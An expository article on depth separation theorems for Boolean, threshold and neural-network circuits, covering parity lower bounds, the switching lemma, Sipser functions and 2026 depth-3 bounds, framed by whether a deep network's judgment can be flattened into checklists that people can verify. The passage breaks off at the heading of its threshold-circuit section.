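# Depth Separation Theorems and the Cost of Flattening Deep Learned Computation

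## Depth, size and what it means to flatten a computation

A depth separation theorem shows that a small circuit or neural network with a certain number of layers can compute some function, but that any circuit or network with fewer layers must be far larger, often exponentially larger, to compute it. Complexity theorists proved the first of these theorems in the 1980s for circuits of logic gates, and researchers have proved similar theorems for neural networks since 2015.

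Depth separation theorems matter to anyone who wants to rewrite a deep network's learned judgment as a list of items that a person can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which people make systematic errors of judgment. A person who cannot assess work on such a task as a whole may still be able to assess its parts, so one proposal is to split the task into subtasks, have people check those, and combine their verdicts into a judgment of the whole. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), oversight must remain reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Bowkis and colleagues say that splitting helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the original task, but they regard it as an open question how far that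 holds for research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend).

Flattening a computation means rewriting it in a form with few layers. The resulting list must also be short enough, because it hardly helps that each item is easy if there are a billion of them. Depth separation theorems are the main mathematical evidence on how much longer the flattened form has to be.

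### Gates, circuits and networks

A gate computes one output from its inputs by a fixed rule. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses a single bit. In a Boolean circuit, wires run without loops from the input bits through gates to one output gate. Xu (2021) sets out the standard measures in *Separating Circuits*. A circuit's size is its number of gates, its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and its width is the largest number of gates in any layer. An input bit or its negation is called a literal, and negations of input bits usually don't count toward these measures.

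The gates in these theorems may have any number of inputs. This is generous, but without it the subject would be trivial, because a depth-3 circuit of two-input gates can depend on at most eight bits, and no function that depends on all of its thousand input bits would have a shallow circuit of any size.

A threshold gate is more powerful than an AND or an OR. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 when the sum reaches a threshold. With all weights equal to 1, a threshold gate on n bits acts as an OR if the threshold is 1, as an AND if it is n, and as a majority vote if it is just over half of n. AC0 is the class of functions computed by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with constant depth and polynomial size, which means the depth stays fixed as n grows and the size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. TC0 is the corresponding class for threshold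 gates.

The units of a neural network also compute weighted sums, but of real numbers, and each unit adds a constant to its sum and then applies an activation function to the result. The commonest activation function in the theorems is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Others are the threshold, which gives 0 or 1, and the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve between them. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, follows the usual convention in defining depth as the number of hidden layers plus one. A network of depth 2 therefore has one hidden layer, and computes a function of the form

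f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_mσ(w_m·x + b_m)

where σ is the activation function, the w's, b's and v's are the adjustable numbers, and m is the width. The output layer only adds. The size of a network is the total number of its hidden units. Some authors count hidden layers instead, so a paper on "two hidden layers" concerns depth 3, and a reader who compares theorems has to watch for a difference of one.

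### Three forms of list

In a flat list, each item depends only on the raw input, and a single final step combines the results, as in a scored checklist. A tree of steps breaks a computation into sub-steps and uses each result only once, so repeated work must be written out each time. In a list with references, each step can use the results of earlier steps.

Each form corresponds to a kind of circuit. A flat list is a circuit or network of depth 2. A tree of steps is what complexity theorists call a formula, which Wesonga (2026) defines in *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* as a circuit where every gate feeds only one other gate. A list with references is a circuit without that restriction. Copying each shared result everywhere it is used turns a list with references into a tree, and the increase in size depends on how much sharing there was.

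### An example: odd or even

Parity is the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of the input bits are 1. It is easy to compute in sequence using XOR, which takes two bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The first step computes the XOR of the first two bits, and each later step computes the XOR of the previous result and the next bit. For 20 bits this takes 19 steps, or 76 if only AND, OR and NOT gates are available, because each XOR then takes four gates. According to *Parity not in AC0*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, a circuit for n bits needs a number of gates proportional to n, whereas Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that a formula, which cannot reuse results, needs on the order of n².

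The natural way to write parity as a flat list is an OR of ANDs, known as disjunctive normal form or DNF. Each AND, or term, describes a pattern in the input, and the answer is 1 if any of the patterns is present. For three bits, the list has four terms, one for each pattern with an odd number of 1s (100, 010, 001 and 111). Broader patterns cannot make the list shorter, as a short proof in the Indian Institute of Science notes shows. If a term left out a variable, we could take an input that satisfies the term and flip that variable's bit. The term would still be satisfied, so the list would still give the answer 1. But the parity would have changed, so one of the two answers would be wrong. Every term must therefore mention all n variables, which means it fits exactly one input. Since 2^(n−1) inputs have an odd number of 1s, the list needs 2^(n−1) terms. For 20 bits that is 524,288 terms,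 compared with 19 two-input steps. An AND of ORs is no shorter, by the same argument with 0 and 1 exchanged. Wesonga has verified the fact about terms in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, as the last step in a proof about parity at larger fixed depths, where the required size is smaller but still grows faster than any polynomial.

No function needs a longer DNF than parity. Lupanov showed in 1961 that every function of n bits has a DNF with at most 2^(n−1) terms, as Blais and Tan (2013) recount in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*. A function chosen at random also needs an enormous DNF, only a little shorter than parity's, but it has no short form at any depth. Shannon's 1949 counting argument, which Xu reproduces, shows that there are too few small circuits to compute more than a tiny fraction of functions, so almost every function of n bits needs about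 2^n/n two-input gates, however they are arranged. Parity is one of the rare functions that have small deep circuits but need very large flat ones. A separation theorem needs such a function, and flattening what a network of manageable size has learned is presumably a worry only for functions of this kind.

Two changes to the example show how much the result depends on its assumptions. The first is to allow some wrong answers. Suppose we split the 20 bits into two blocks of ten, list the 512 odd patterns of each block, and answer 1 if the input contains any listed pattern. This takes 1,024 terms instead of 524,288, and the answer is wrong only for the quarter of inputs in which both blocks are odd. Blais and Tan proved more generally that a DNF with 2^((1−2ε)n) terms can agree with the parity of n bits on all but a fraction ε of inputs, and that one cannot do much better. This is a huge saving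 over computing parity exactly, but for any fixed ε below one half, the number of terms still grows exponentially with n.

The other change is to allow more powerful items. Each item can be a threshold gate that tests whether the input contains at least k 1s, with k running from one up to the number of bits. The output is the sum of the answers with alternating signs, plus for odd k and minus for even k. If seven bits are 1, the first seven tests succeed and the signs cancel in pairs, leaving a total of 1. If eight bits are 1, the total is 0. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) gives this construction with d + 1 threshold units in a single hidden layer for d bits, which makes 21 units for our 20 bits. A claim that a function "needs depth" must therefore specify what a single unit can do, since parity is exponentially hard for a flat list of patterns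 but easy for a flat list of threshold gates.

### What one hidden layer can do

In 1989 several authors proved versions of the universal approximation theorem, which shows that neural networks with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function. This might seem to settle the whole question for neural networks. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that for any continuous function f on the n-dimensional unit cube and any ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units whose output differs from f by less than ε at every point of the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, reached the same conclusion by another route and for a wider range of target functions, and Funahashi published a closely related theorem the same year. Later work extended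 the result to every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, including ReLU, and Zhao (2026) states it in that form in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

A learned judgment that varies continuously with its input therefore always has a flat form, as close to the original as one likes, but the theorem gives no useful bound on the size of that form. Cybenko assumed no limit on the number of units or on their weights, and the proof supplies none because it proceeds by contradiction. It shows that if the networks could not get close to every continuous function, a mathematical object would have to exist that does not, and it never constructs a network whose units could be counted. Hornik and colleagues wrote that their results do not address how many units a given accuracy requires, and Cybenko suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

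The suspicion rested on the curse of dimensionality, which a direct construction illustrates. In one dimension, Zhao explains, one can approximate a function with a staircase by cutting the interval into short pieces and placing at each cut a threshold unit that adds the change in the function since the previous cut. If the function never rises or falls more steeply than ρ, about ρ/ε units give accuracy ε. For a slope of 5 and an accuracy of 0.01, that means about 500 units, a manageable number. In d dimensions, the same method requires cutting a cube into cells, and with only ten divisions along each side, a cube in 20 dimensions has 10^20 cells.

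The staircase construction needs many units, but a cleverer arrangement might do as well with a few hundred. Ruling this out requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no shallow network below a certain size can match the staircase's accuracy. The universal approximation theorem establishes what shallow networks can approximate, but not how large they must be, so NYU Tandon's course notes *The role of depth* (2022) restrict the question about depth to networks of "reasonable" width.

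### How to read a separation theorem

Nearly all separation theorems have the same form. For every input dimension d, there is a function f_d that a network of some depth can compute with size polynomial in d. Every network of a stated smaller depth needs at least 2^(cd) units to approximate f_d within error ε, where c is a positive constant. Proving the first claim requires constructing the deep network, and proving the second, the lower bound, is nearly always harder.

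Eldan and Shamir proved a theorem of this kind for depths 3 and 2. Their depth-3 network has width at most proportional to d^(19/4), and any depth-2 network whose width is below c·e^(cd) has a mean squared error of at least c. They do not compute c, which is typical of such theorems, so the result describes how the required width grows with d but gives no numerical bound for a particular d, such as 20. The exact count of 524,288 for parity is unusual.

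The implications of such a theorem depend on its conditions, beginning with the target function. The target's most important property is its Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. A function that oscillates exponentially many times is hard for a small shallow network to approximate, but it is a poor model of a judgment that should be similar for similar cases. Eldan and Shamir's target is fairly well behaved. It takes values between −2 and 2, is nearly a function of distance from the origin alone, and has a Lipschitz constant polynomial in d.

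A lower bound that holds at a constant error ε shows that small shallow networks cannot approximate the function even roughly. If the bound holds only when ε is exponentially small, a small shallow network may still be accurate enough for any practical purpose.

Most theorems about networks measure average error over inputs drawn from a probability distribution chosen for the theorem, and that choice can determine whether a separation holds. Safran cites a result of Hsu and colleagues that, for inputs spread uniformly over the cube from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate any target with a bounded Lipschitz constant to any fixed accuracy. A separation at constant accuracy for such a target must therefore use some other distribution, which real inputs may not resemble.

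Some lower bounds apply only to shallow networks whose weights stay below a given limit, so a small shallow network with enormous weights might still approximate the function. Eldan and Shamir's lower bound holds for weights of any size.

Finally, computing a function exactly differs from approximating it, as the two-block list for parity illustrated. Safran notes that no depth-2 ReLU network of any finite width computes the maximum of three numbers exactly. By the universal approximation theorem, however, such networks can approximate it arbitrarily well on any bounded region. Exact computation is a stricter requirement on the shallow network, so lower bounds tend to be easier to prove, but they are also less informative for anyone who would accept a good approximation.

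These conditions are not independent. Multiplying all the inputs by 1,000 and dividing the first-layer weights by 1,000 leaves the network's output values and number of units unchanged, but makes the input region 1,000 times wider and the function 1,000 times less steep. For exact computation, Safran therefore considers the radius of the input region times the Lipschitz constant, divided by the range of the output, which such rescaling doesn't change. A target with a Lipschitz constant of 1 may effectively be as steep as one with a much larger constant if its inputs are spread over an exponentially large region.

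## Circuits of AND and OR gates, 1977 to 2026

Lupanov's theorem shows that flattening a Boolean circuit to depth 2 never takes more than 2^(n−1) terms. Leslie Valiant proved the oldest theorem on how much a third layer can save in 1977. He showed that any circuit of two-input gates with size proportional to n and depth proportional to log n has an equivalent of depth 3 with 2^O(n/log log n) gates (all logarithms here are to base 2). O(m) stands for a quantity that is at most some constant times m, Ω(m) for one that is at least some positive constant times m, and ω(m) for one that eventually exceeds every constant multiple of m.

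### Cutting wires and guessing their values

Valiant's conversion cuts a small fraction of the wires, tries every combination of values for them, and checks each combination piece by piece. Viola and Sundaram (2009), in *Log-depth linear-size ⊆ depth-3 subexponential-size*, write out the proof. They number the gates so that the numbers increase along every wire, and write each number in binary with k bits, where 2^k is the depth. They then sort the wires into k classes by the most significant bit in which the numbers at a wire's two ends differ. The smallest class holds at most 1/k of the wires. If they cut those wires and delete the corresponding bit from every gate's number, the numbers still increase along every remaining wire. The numbers now have k − 1 bits, so the depth is halved.

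The depth starts at a constant times log n, so k is roughly log log n. After a constant number of rounds, the depth is (log n)/2 and the total number of cut wires is O(n/log log n). With two-input gates, a value computed in depth (log n)/2 can depend on at most 2^((log n)/2) = √n inputs, so the value on each cut wire now depends on at most √n input bits and other cut wires.

Suppose we guess the value on every cut wire and guess 1 for the output. We can test the guess by recomputing each value from the few bits it depends on and comparing the result with the guessed value. If every comparison succeeds, the guess matches what the original circuit computes, so the output is 1. Each comparison involves about √n bits, so it can be written as an AND of roughly 2^√n ORs. Requiring all the comparisons to succeed adds another AND, which merges with the existing ones. Taking an OR over all 2^O(n/log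 log n) guesses gives a circuit with three layers.

Viola and Sundaram illustrate this with a four-bit circuit for (¬x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃)) AND ((x₂ AND x₃) OR x₄). Cutting four wires, a to d, gives the equations a = x₁, b = ¬a, c = x₂ AND x₃, d = x₂ AND x₃, and 1 = (b OR c) AND (d OR x₄). The circuit outputs 1 exactly when some choice of a, b, c and d satisfies all five equations.

Almost all the gates in the depth-3 circuit come from the OR over guesses. Oded Goldreich's note *On simple functions, non-determinism, and depth-three circuits* describes this OR as a replacement for non-determinism, in which a computation is given the correct guesses. If the input includes the correct values, the OR is unnecessary, and one can cut every wire and check each two-input gate separately. Viola and Sundaram point to the same effect in the proof that the satisfiability problem is NP-complete, where a polynomial-size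 circuit of depth 2 verifies an entire computation once it has the intermediate values. Valiant's flat form needs many gates because it has to work from the raw input alone. A record of the intermediate results makes a short flat check possible, but such a record is itself a list with references.

The theorem also saves less over a plain list of patterns than it seems to. For a circuit with 4n wires and depth 4 log n, Viola and Sundaram's formula allows for 12n/log log n cut wires. This is less than n only when n exceeds 2^4096, so for inputs of any realistic length the theorem is no better than listing the patterns. Better bounds are known for trees of steps, at least when they contain no NOT gates. *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (Rossman, Servedio and Tan, 2015) cites a 1984 result of Klawe, Paul, Pippenger and Yannakakis that any such tree of size proportional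 to n has an equivalent of depth k with size 2^O(k·n^(1/(k−1))), which is 2^O(√n) at depth 3.

Valiant's theorem implies that a function needing more than 2^O(n/log log n) gates at depth 3 has no circuit of linear size and logarithmic depth. Most functions need that many gates, by Shannon's counting argument, but nobody has proved that any explicit function does, meaning one that a fast algorithm computes.

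Algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers and whose outputs are polynomials, are easier to flatten. According to *Lecture 10*, course notes from the University of Waterloo, any circuit of size s for a polynomial of degree d has an equivalent of size polynomial in s and d and depth about log d × (log s + log d). Flattening further takes more gates. Gupta, Kamath, Kayal and Saptharishi showed in 2013 that, over the rational numbers, a polynomial in n variables with a small circuit also has a depth-3 circuit of size about n^√d, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas proved in 2021 that algebraic circuits of any constant depth need more than polynomial size to compute an explicit polynomial that comes from multiplying d matrices of size n by n. *Raise the constant-depth arithmetic exponent*, a web page that tracks the problem, lists the best lower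 bound as of August 2026 as n^Ω(d^(1/φ^(2Δ))), where Δ is the number of layers of multiplication and φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. This holds for d up to about log n/log log n, so the bound is more than polynomial but far from exponential.

### The switching lemma

Complexity theorists first used parity to prove that flattening a Boolean circuit must sometimes make it much larger. Rossman and colleagues recount how the bounds grew. In 1981 Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved that computing the parity of n bits needs more than polynomial size at any fixed depth, and in 1983 Ajtai independently proved a stronger bound of n^Ω(log n). Yao improved on this in 1985, and in 1986 Johan Håstad proved the best possible bound, 2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))) at depth d. At depth 3 with n = 2^20, or about a million bits, and ignoring constants, Furst, Saxe and Sipser's bound is about 2^42 gates, Ajtai's is 2^400, and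 Håstad's is 2^1024.

Håstad's proof removes one layer of the circuit at a time. Suppose the bottom two layers are ORs of ANDs and the layer above them consists of ANDs. If we rewrite each OR of ANDs as an AND of ORs, its top AND merges with the AND above it, and the circuit loses a layer. But this rewriting generally makes the circuit much larger. For example, an OR of ten ANDs, each with ten inputs of its own, becomes an AND of 10^10 ORs. The switching lemma shows that the rewriting needs far fewer ORs after we fix most of the input bits at random.

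*Circuit Lower Bounds for Parity Using the Switching Lemma* (Trevisan, 2012) states the lemma for an OR of ANDs in which each AND has at most k literals. A random fraction p of the input bits is left free, and each of the others is set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin. Except with probability at most (7pk)^t, a decision tree of depth t can compute the resulting function. Such a tree reads at most t bits, one at a time, and can choose each bit based on the values of the earlier ones. The function can then be written as either an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs, with at most t literals in each inner gate. For the first form, each path ending in 1 gives an AND of the literals along it. For the second, each path ending in 0 gives an OR of the negations of its literals.

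The bound doesn't depend on the number of ANDs, which may be enormous. A later proof by Alexander Razborov shows why. A restriction (a choice of which bits to fix, and how) is bad if the function still needs a tree deeper than t after it is applied. Given a bad restriction, one can go through the ANDs it leaves undecided and fix t more bits to make them true. One can recover the old restriction from the new one with a short hint for each of the t bits, giving its position among the k literals of its AND and a few bits about the path through the tree. The hints therefore have at most (constant × k)^t possible values. A bit is free with probability p and takes a particular fixed value with probability (1−p)/2, so the old restriction's probability is (2p/(1−p))^t times the new one's. For each value of the hints, the new restrictions have a total probability of at most 1, so the bad ones have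 a total probability of at most (constant × pk)^t.

Parity suits this argument because fixing some of its bits leaves the parity of the rest, or its negation. Suppose a depth-d circuit with S gates computes the parity of n bits. Trevisan first applies the lemma to the bottom gates alone, with k = 1, p = 1/14 and t = log S. Each gate then has a probability below (1/2)^(log S) = 1/S of reading more than log S free bits, so some restriction leaves n/14 bits free and every bottom gate reading at most log S of them.

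Each later round uses k = log S, p = 1/(14 log S) and t = log S. Again the chance of failure is below 1/S for each gate, so some restriction lets us rewrite all the bottom pairs of layers and merge a layer away. The round costs one layer and divides the number of free bits by 14 log S. After d − 2 rounds we have a depth-2 circuit for the parity of n/(14·(14 log S)^(d−2)) bits, with at most log S literals in each bottom gate. But at depth 2 every term for parity must mention every bit. Hence

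log S ≥ n/(14·(14 log S)^(d−2)), or equivalently (14 log S)^(d−1) ≥ n,

which gives S ≥ 2^(n^(1/(d−1))/14). Xu obtains 10 in place of 14.

The constant in Trevisan's bound matters a good deal at ordinary input sizes. At depth 3, the bound exceeds a billion gates only from about 175,000 bits upward, and for 100 bits it is less than two gates. Paturi, Pudlák and Zane showed a much sharper bound for this depth, which is tight: parity needs Ω(n^(1/4)·2^√n) gates (reported in Gurumukhani, Kleber and colleagues, 2026, *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three*).

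### Parity on 100 bits

The circuits that match these bounds divide the input into blocks. *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (Lecomte and Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the depth-3 version, which goes back to Klawe and colleagues. For 100 bits, the circuit uses ten blocks of ten. The parity of all 100 bits is the parity of the ten block parities, which can be written as an OR of 512 ANDs. Each AND specifies which blocks are odd and which are even, so the circuit needs every block's parity and its negation. Each of these is an AND of 512 ORs, and this AND merges with the one that uses it. The circuit therefore has 10 × 2 × 512 = 10,240 ORs at the bottom, 512 ANDs in the middle and one OR at the top, for a total of 10,753 gates.

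With a fourth layer, we can arrange the bits as five groups of five blocks of four and repeat the idea, which takes 577 gates.

| Depth | Arrangement | AND, OR and NOT gates for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A list of all the odd patterns | 2^99 + 1, about 6 × 10^29 |
| 3 | Ten blocks of ten bits | 10,753 |
| 4 | Five groups of five blocks of four bits | 577 |
| No limit | 99 two-input XOR steps in sequence | 396 |

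Nearly all of the increase in size from flattening parity comes in the step from three layers to two. Adding one layer of intermediate results, the ten block parities, shortens the list from an impossible length to that of a long manual. The general construction follows the same pattern for longer inputs. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (2026) gives its size as n·2^(n^(1/c)) at depth c + 1. For a million bits, the exponent n^(1/c) is 1,000 at depth 3, 100 at depth 4, 32 at depth 5 and 10 at depth 7.

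Counting gates makes the depth-3 circuit look smaller than it would if written out as a tree of steps, because its 512 middle gates share the ORs below them. Each middle gate reads 5,120 of those ORs, so the tree has about 2.6 million bottom items.

The bottom gates above read ten bits each. If they read fewer, the circuit needs more of them. According to Gurumukhani and colleagues, Paturi, Pudlák and Zane also proved that a depth-3 circuit for parity whose bottom gates read at most k bits needs Ω(2^(n/k)) gates. For 100 bits and k = 3, that is about ten billion, leaving out the constant. The size is similar for majority, the function that outputs 1 when at least half the bits are 1. Gurumukhani and colleagues show that its depth-3 size, with bottom gates that read three bits, is (2/6^(1/4))^n up to a polynomial factor, or roughly 1.28^n.

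### Separating each depth from the next

In 1983 Michael Sipser introduced functions that have small circuits with a given number of layers, say five, but need much larger ones with one layer fewer. Parity doesn't have this property, because it has no small circuit at any constant depth. A Sipser function of depth d on n bits is a tree with d alternating layers of AND and OR gates. Each gate has about n^(1/d) inputs, and each input bit feeds exactly one gate.

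For example, suppose a plan is acceptable if it meets ten requirements, any one of ten justifications is enough to meet a requirement, and a justification holds if all ten of its supporting facts are true. If no two justifications share a fact, this is a Sipser function of 1,000 bits and depth 3, and it takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 gates. A flat OR of ANDs needs a term for every way of choosing one justification for each requirement, which makes 10^10 terms of 100 facts each. To see why every term is needed, consider an input whose only true facts are the 100 behind one such choice. The plan is acceptable, but would not be if any of these facts were false, so any term that accepts this input must include all 100. That term rejects the corresponding input for any other choice, so each choice needs its own term. An AND of ORs is even larger, with 10^11 ORs.

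The proof is harder for larger depths. Sipser's lower bound for depth d − 1 was barely more than polynomial. In 1986 Håstad raised it to 2^(n^Ω(1/d)) for a slight variant of the functions, which a circuit of depth d can compute with a number of gates proportional to n. His argument again fixes input bits at random, but in a pattern fitted to the tree. With independent coin flips, an AND gate with many inputs would almost always receive a 0, which would fix its output and leave too little of the function for the proof to work.

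The blow-up for Sipser functions comes from the alternation between AND and OR, and a single missing layer is enough to cause it. It doesn't come from losing shared results, because Sipser functions are already trees of steps, where each result is used only once.

### Rewritings that are right slightly more than half the time

All these bounds concern circuits that compute a function exactly. Someone flattening a judgment might accept a few errors, and the two-block list showed that allowing errors makes depth-2 circuits for parity much smaller. In 2007, O'Donnell and Wimmer took a first step toward ruling out such approximations. They constructed a function that has a linear-size depth-3 circuit and proved that any depth-2 circuit with up to 2^O(n/log n) gates errs on at least 1% of inputs.

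Rossman and colleagues, joined by Håstad for the journal version, proved a far stronger statement for every depth. They define a Sipser function of depth d that any circuit of depth d − 1 with at most 2^(n^(1/(6(d−1)))) gates matches on at most a fraction 1/2 + n^(−Ω(1/d)) of all inputs. Always answering 0 or always answering 1 is right at least half the time, so the shallow circuit can barely improve on a constant answer. No bound of this kind can be much stronger, because some single input bit or constant answer always agrees with a Sipser function on at least 1/2 + Ω(1/n) of inputs. This holds because changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the function's output from 1 to 0.

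The proof was difficult because restrictions fitted to the tree are not uniformly random, so applying them reveals little about how often the shallow circuit and the Sipser function agree on uniformly random inputs. Rossman and colleagues replaced them with random projections, which fix some bits and tie free bits together in groups, turning each group into one new variable. They chose the probabilities so that applying the sequence of projections and then setting the remaining variables at random produces a uniformly random input. The shallow circuit collapses under these projections, while the Sipser function keeps its structure.

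The theorem settled a conjecture from the 1980s that the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes above NP, is infinite relative to a random oracle. *A Tighter Grip on Circuit Depth* (2015) lists this among several open problems, 20 to 30 years old, that the paper solved. A consequence that matters more for flattening concerns total influence, the average number of input bits that, flipped individually, would change a function's output. Linial, Mansour and Nisan, and later Boppana, had shown that functions with small shallow circuits have low total influence, and Gil Kalai asked whether the converse holds approximately. Rossman and colleagues showed that it does not by constructing a function with total influence O(log n) that shallow circuits of far more than polynomial size cannot predict noticeably better than a coin flip, even if their depth may grow slowly with n. A judgment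 can thus be stable, in that changing one detail seldom changes the verdict, and still have no short flat form that is even roughly right.

The bound is again much weaker at concrete input sizes than the asymptotic statement suggests. For d = 3 and a million input bits, the permitted size 2^(n^(1/12)) is about nine gates, and it reaches a thousand gates only at 10^12 bits. The theorem also weights all inputs equally, but the inputs on which a judgment matters may be a small, atypical fraction.

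### The bounds of 2026

For forty years no one proved a bound above Håstad's 2^Ω(n^(1/(d−1))) for any explicit function, even at depth 3. The best depth-3 bound, 2^(1.282√n), proved by Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane in 2005, improved only the constant in the exponent. Majority had long been the favourite candidate for a stronger bound. Its obvious depth-3 circuit counts the 1s in each block of inputs and combines the counts, using 2^O(√(n log n)) gates, and many researchers believed this was optimal.

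In September 2026 Lecomte and Ramakrishnan showed that every symmetric function, meaning one that depends only on how many of its input bits are 1, has depth-d circuits of size 2^O(n^(1/(d−1))). Parity is therefore as hard as a symmetric function can be. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the construction after they asked it to improve the lower bound for majority.

A circuit can certify the total number of 1s without fixing the count in each block. For example, if the bits are divided into three blocks whose numbers of 1s leave three different remainders on division by 3, the remainders are 0, 1 and 2 in some order, so the total is a multiple of 3. With about √n blocks, a test can check that the remainders are all different by comparing two blocks at a time, so each comparison reads only about 2√n bits. Adding fixed shifts to the counts lets the test certify any chosen remainder for the total,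 and two tests with consecutive numbers of blocks determine the total exactly. The fraction of suitable inputs that pass a test with k blocks is about e^(−k), compared with k^(−k) for a test that prescribes every block's count. An OR of 2^O(√n) tests is therefore enough to cover all the inputs.

A new proof of the old bound for parity appeared the same month. Korten (2026), in *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths*, starts at the output gate and reasons about the subcircuits just below it, whereas Håstad's method works upward from the inputs. Håstad, Jukna and Pudlák had used the top-down approach for depth 3 in the 1990s, and others had extended it to depth 4. GPT-6 Astra autonomously produced a version for every depth, with the weaker bound of 2^(n^(3^(−d))), and Korten then improved the bound to the optimal exponent.

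In a manuscript dated September 23, 2026, OpenAI broke the depth-3 barrier by proving that an explicit function needs 2^ω(√n) gates at depth 3 when the output gate is an OR. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, the proof comes with a Lean formalization of 179 files. Part of the function's input is data, and the rest describes a hash function and the coefficients of a polynomial. The function hashes the data, evaluates the polynomial at the result and tests whether one part of the answer is zero. With random coefficients, the outputs look like independent coin flips on any moderately large set of data values.

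The new argument also fixes input bits at random, but it fixes fewer of them. After some trimming, a depth-3 circuit with S gates is an OR of at most S smaller circuits, each an AND of ORs with at most k literals per OR, where k is about log S. The switching lemma is useful only when p, the probability that a bit stays free, is below 1/(5k). About n/(5k) bits then stay free, which is where the square root comes from. OpenAI's lemma allows p to be b/k for larger constants b. It expresses the restricted AND of ORs as a weighted sum of ANDs of narrow ORs, though it doesn't make the restricted circuit itself simple. The coefficients can be positive or negative, and their total size stays bounded on average. A target function that has almost no correlation with any AND of narrow ORs therefore has almost none with the original AND of ORs.

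This gives a lower bound on S. The target is 1 on about half of all inputs, and the circuit's top OR has at most S branches, so some branch accepts at least about 1/(2S) of the inputs, all with answer 1. That branch's correlation with the target is therefore at least about 1/(2S). If m bits stay free and the target's correlation with every AND of width-b ORs is at most 2^(−Ω(m)), then log S is Ω(m). *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) uses a form in which m is about bn/(64k). Since k is about log S, (log S)² is Ω(bn), so S is at least 2^Ω(√(bn)). This bound exceeds the square-root barrier when b can grow with n.

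Parity cannot have the property that the argument requires, because it has depth-3 circuits of size 2^O(√n). An AND of ORs of width b can check that every block of b bits has an even number of 1s. It accepts a fraction 2^(−m/b) of the inputs, and parity is 0 on all of them. Its correlation with parity therefore grows with b, which cancels the gain.

The next two improvements allow b to grow faster. The target must have a small correlation with every AND of width-b ORs, which is harder to prove when there are more of them. Nikolai Chukhin broke each AND into pieces with few ORs, which reduces the number of cases and lets b be about log n/log log n. This gives a lower bound of 2^Ω((n log n/log log n)^(1/(d−1))) at every fixed depth d ≥ 3 for a simple function, the sum of z_(i+j)·x_i·y_j over all i and j, modulo 2. Xie reports the same bound for OpenAI's original function.

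Li and Zhong instead describe each piece by a short list of inputs that it accepts. An input belongs to the piece if, at every choice of b positions, its bits match those of some input on the list. With b = 2, the list 000 and 110 describes only those two inputs, because the first two bits must agree. With b = 1, it also admits 010 and 100. There are few enough short lists that b can be proportional to log n, which gives a lower bound of 2^Ω((n log n)^(1/(d−1))) for Chukhin's function, OpenAI's function and a third called inverse trace. Inverse trace treats its input as an element of a finite field and outputs one bit derived from the reciprocal.

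For inverse trace, Li and Zhong also bound how well a smaller circuit can approximate the function. A depth-3 circuit with up to 2^(n^(2/5)) gates does better than chance by at most 2^(−Ω(n^(1/5) log n)). They also construct circuits of size 2^O(√n·log n) at depth 9, so this function, too, needs far fewer gates as the number of layers grows. Their best depth-3 circuit is no smaller than the full list of patterns, and the smallest possible size at that depth remains unknown.

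The gain over Håstad's bound is modest at practical input lengths. For n = 2^20, replacing √n with √(n log n) multiplies the depth-3 exponent by about 4.5, ignoring constants. Gurumukhani and colleagues judge that the constant in OpenAI's bound is substantially worse than the one Paturi, Pudlák and Zane obtained for parity, so the older bound may still be larger at such lengths. Li and Zhong show that their method cannot get beyond about √(n log n) in the exponent at depth 3, because the lists must grow exponentially with b. At n = 2^20, that exponent is about 4,600 and the exponent in Valiant's conversion is about 243,000, both without constants. No one knows where between the two the exponent for flattening to depth 3 lies for the hardest functions that have circuits of linear size and logarithmic depth.

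## Threshold circuits, 1987 to 2026

The bounds for AND and OR gates apply to checklists whose items are each met by a particular pattern of facts. A scored checklist is more flexible because its items can depend on weighted counts of facts. Suppose a building inspector records yes-or-no facts, and one item on the form is met if at least two of the three exits are clear. That item is a threshold gate with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. Each item the building meets adds points to its score or subtracts them, and the building passes if the score reaches a pass mark. This final step is also a threshold gate, so the whole form is a threshold circuit of depth 2.

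A scoring form that gave points directly for single facts would be one threshold gate. Minsky and Papert observed in 1969 that no such gate gets the parity of two bits right on more than three of the four inputs.

### Parity becomes easy

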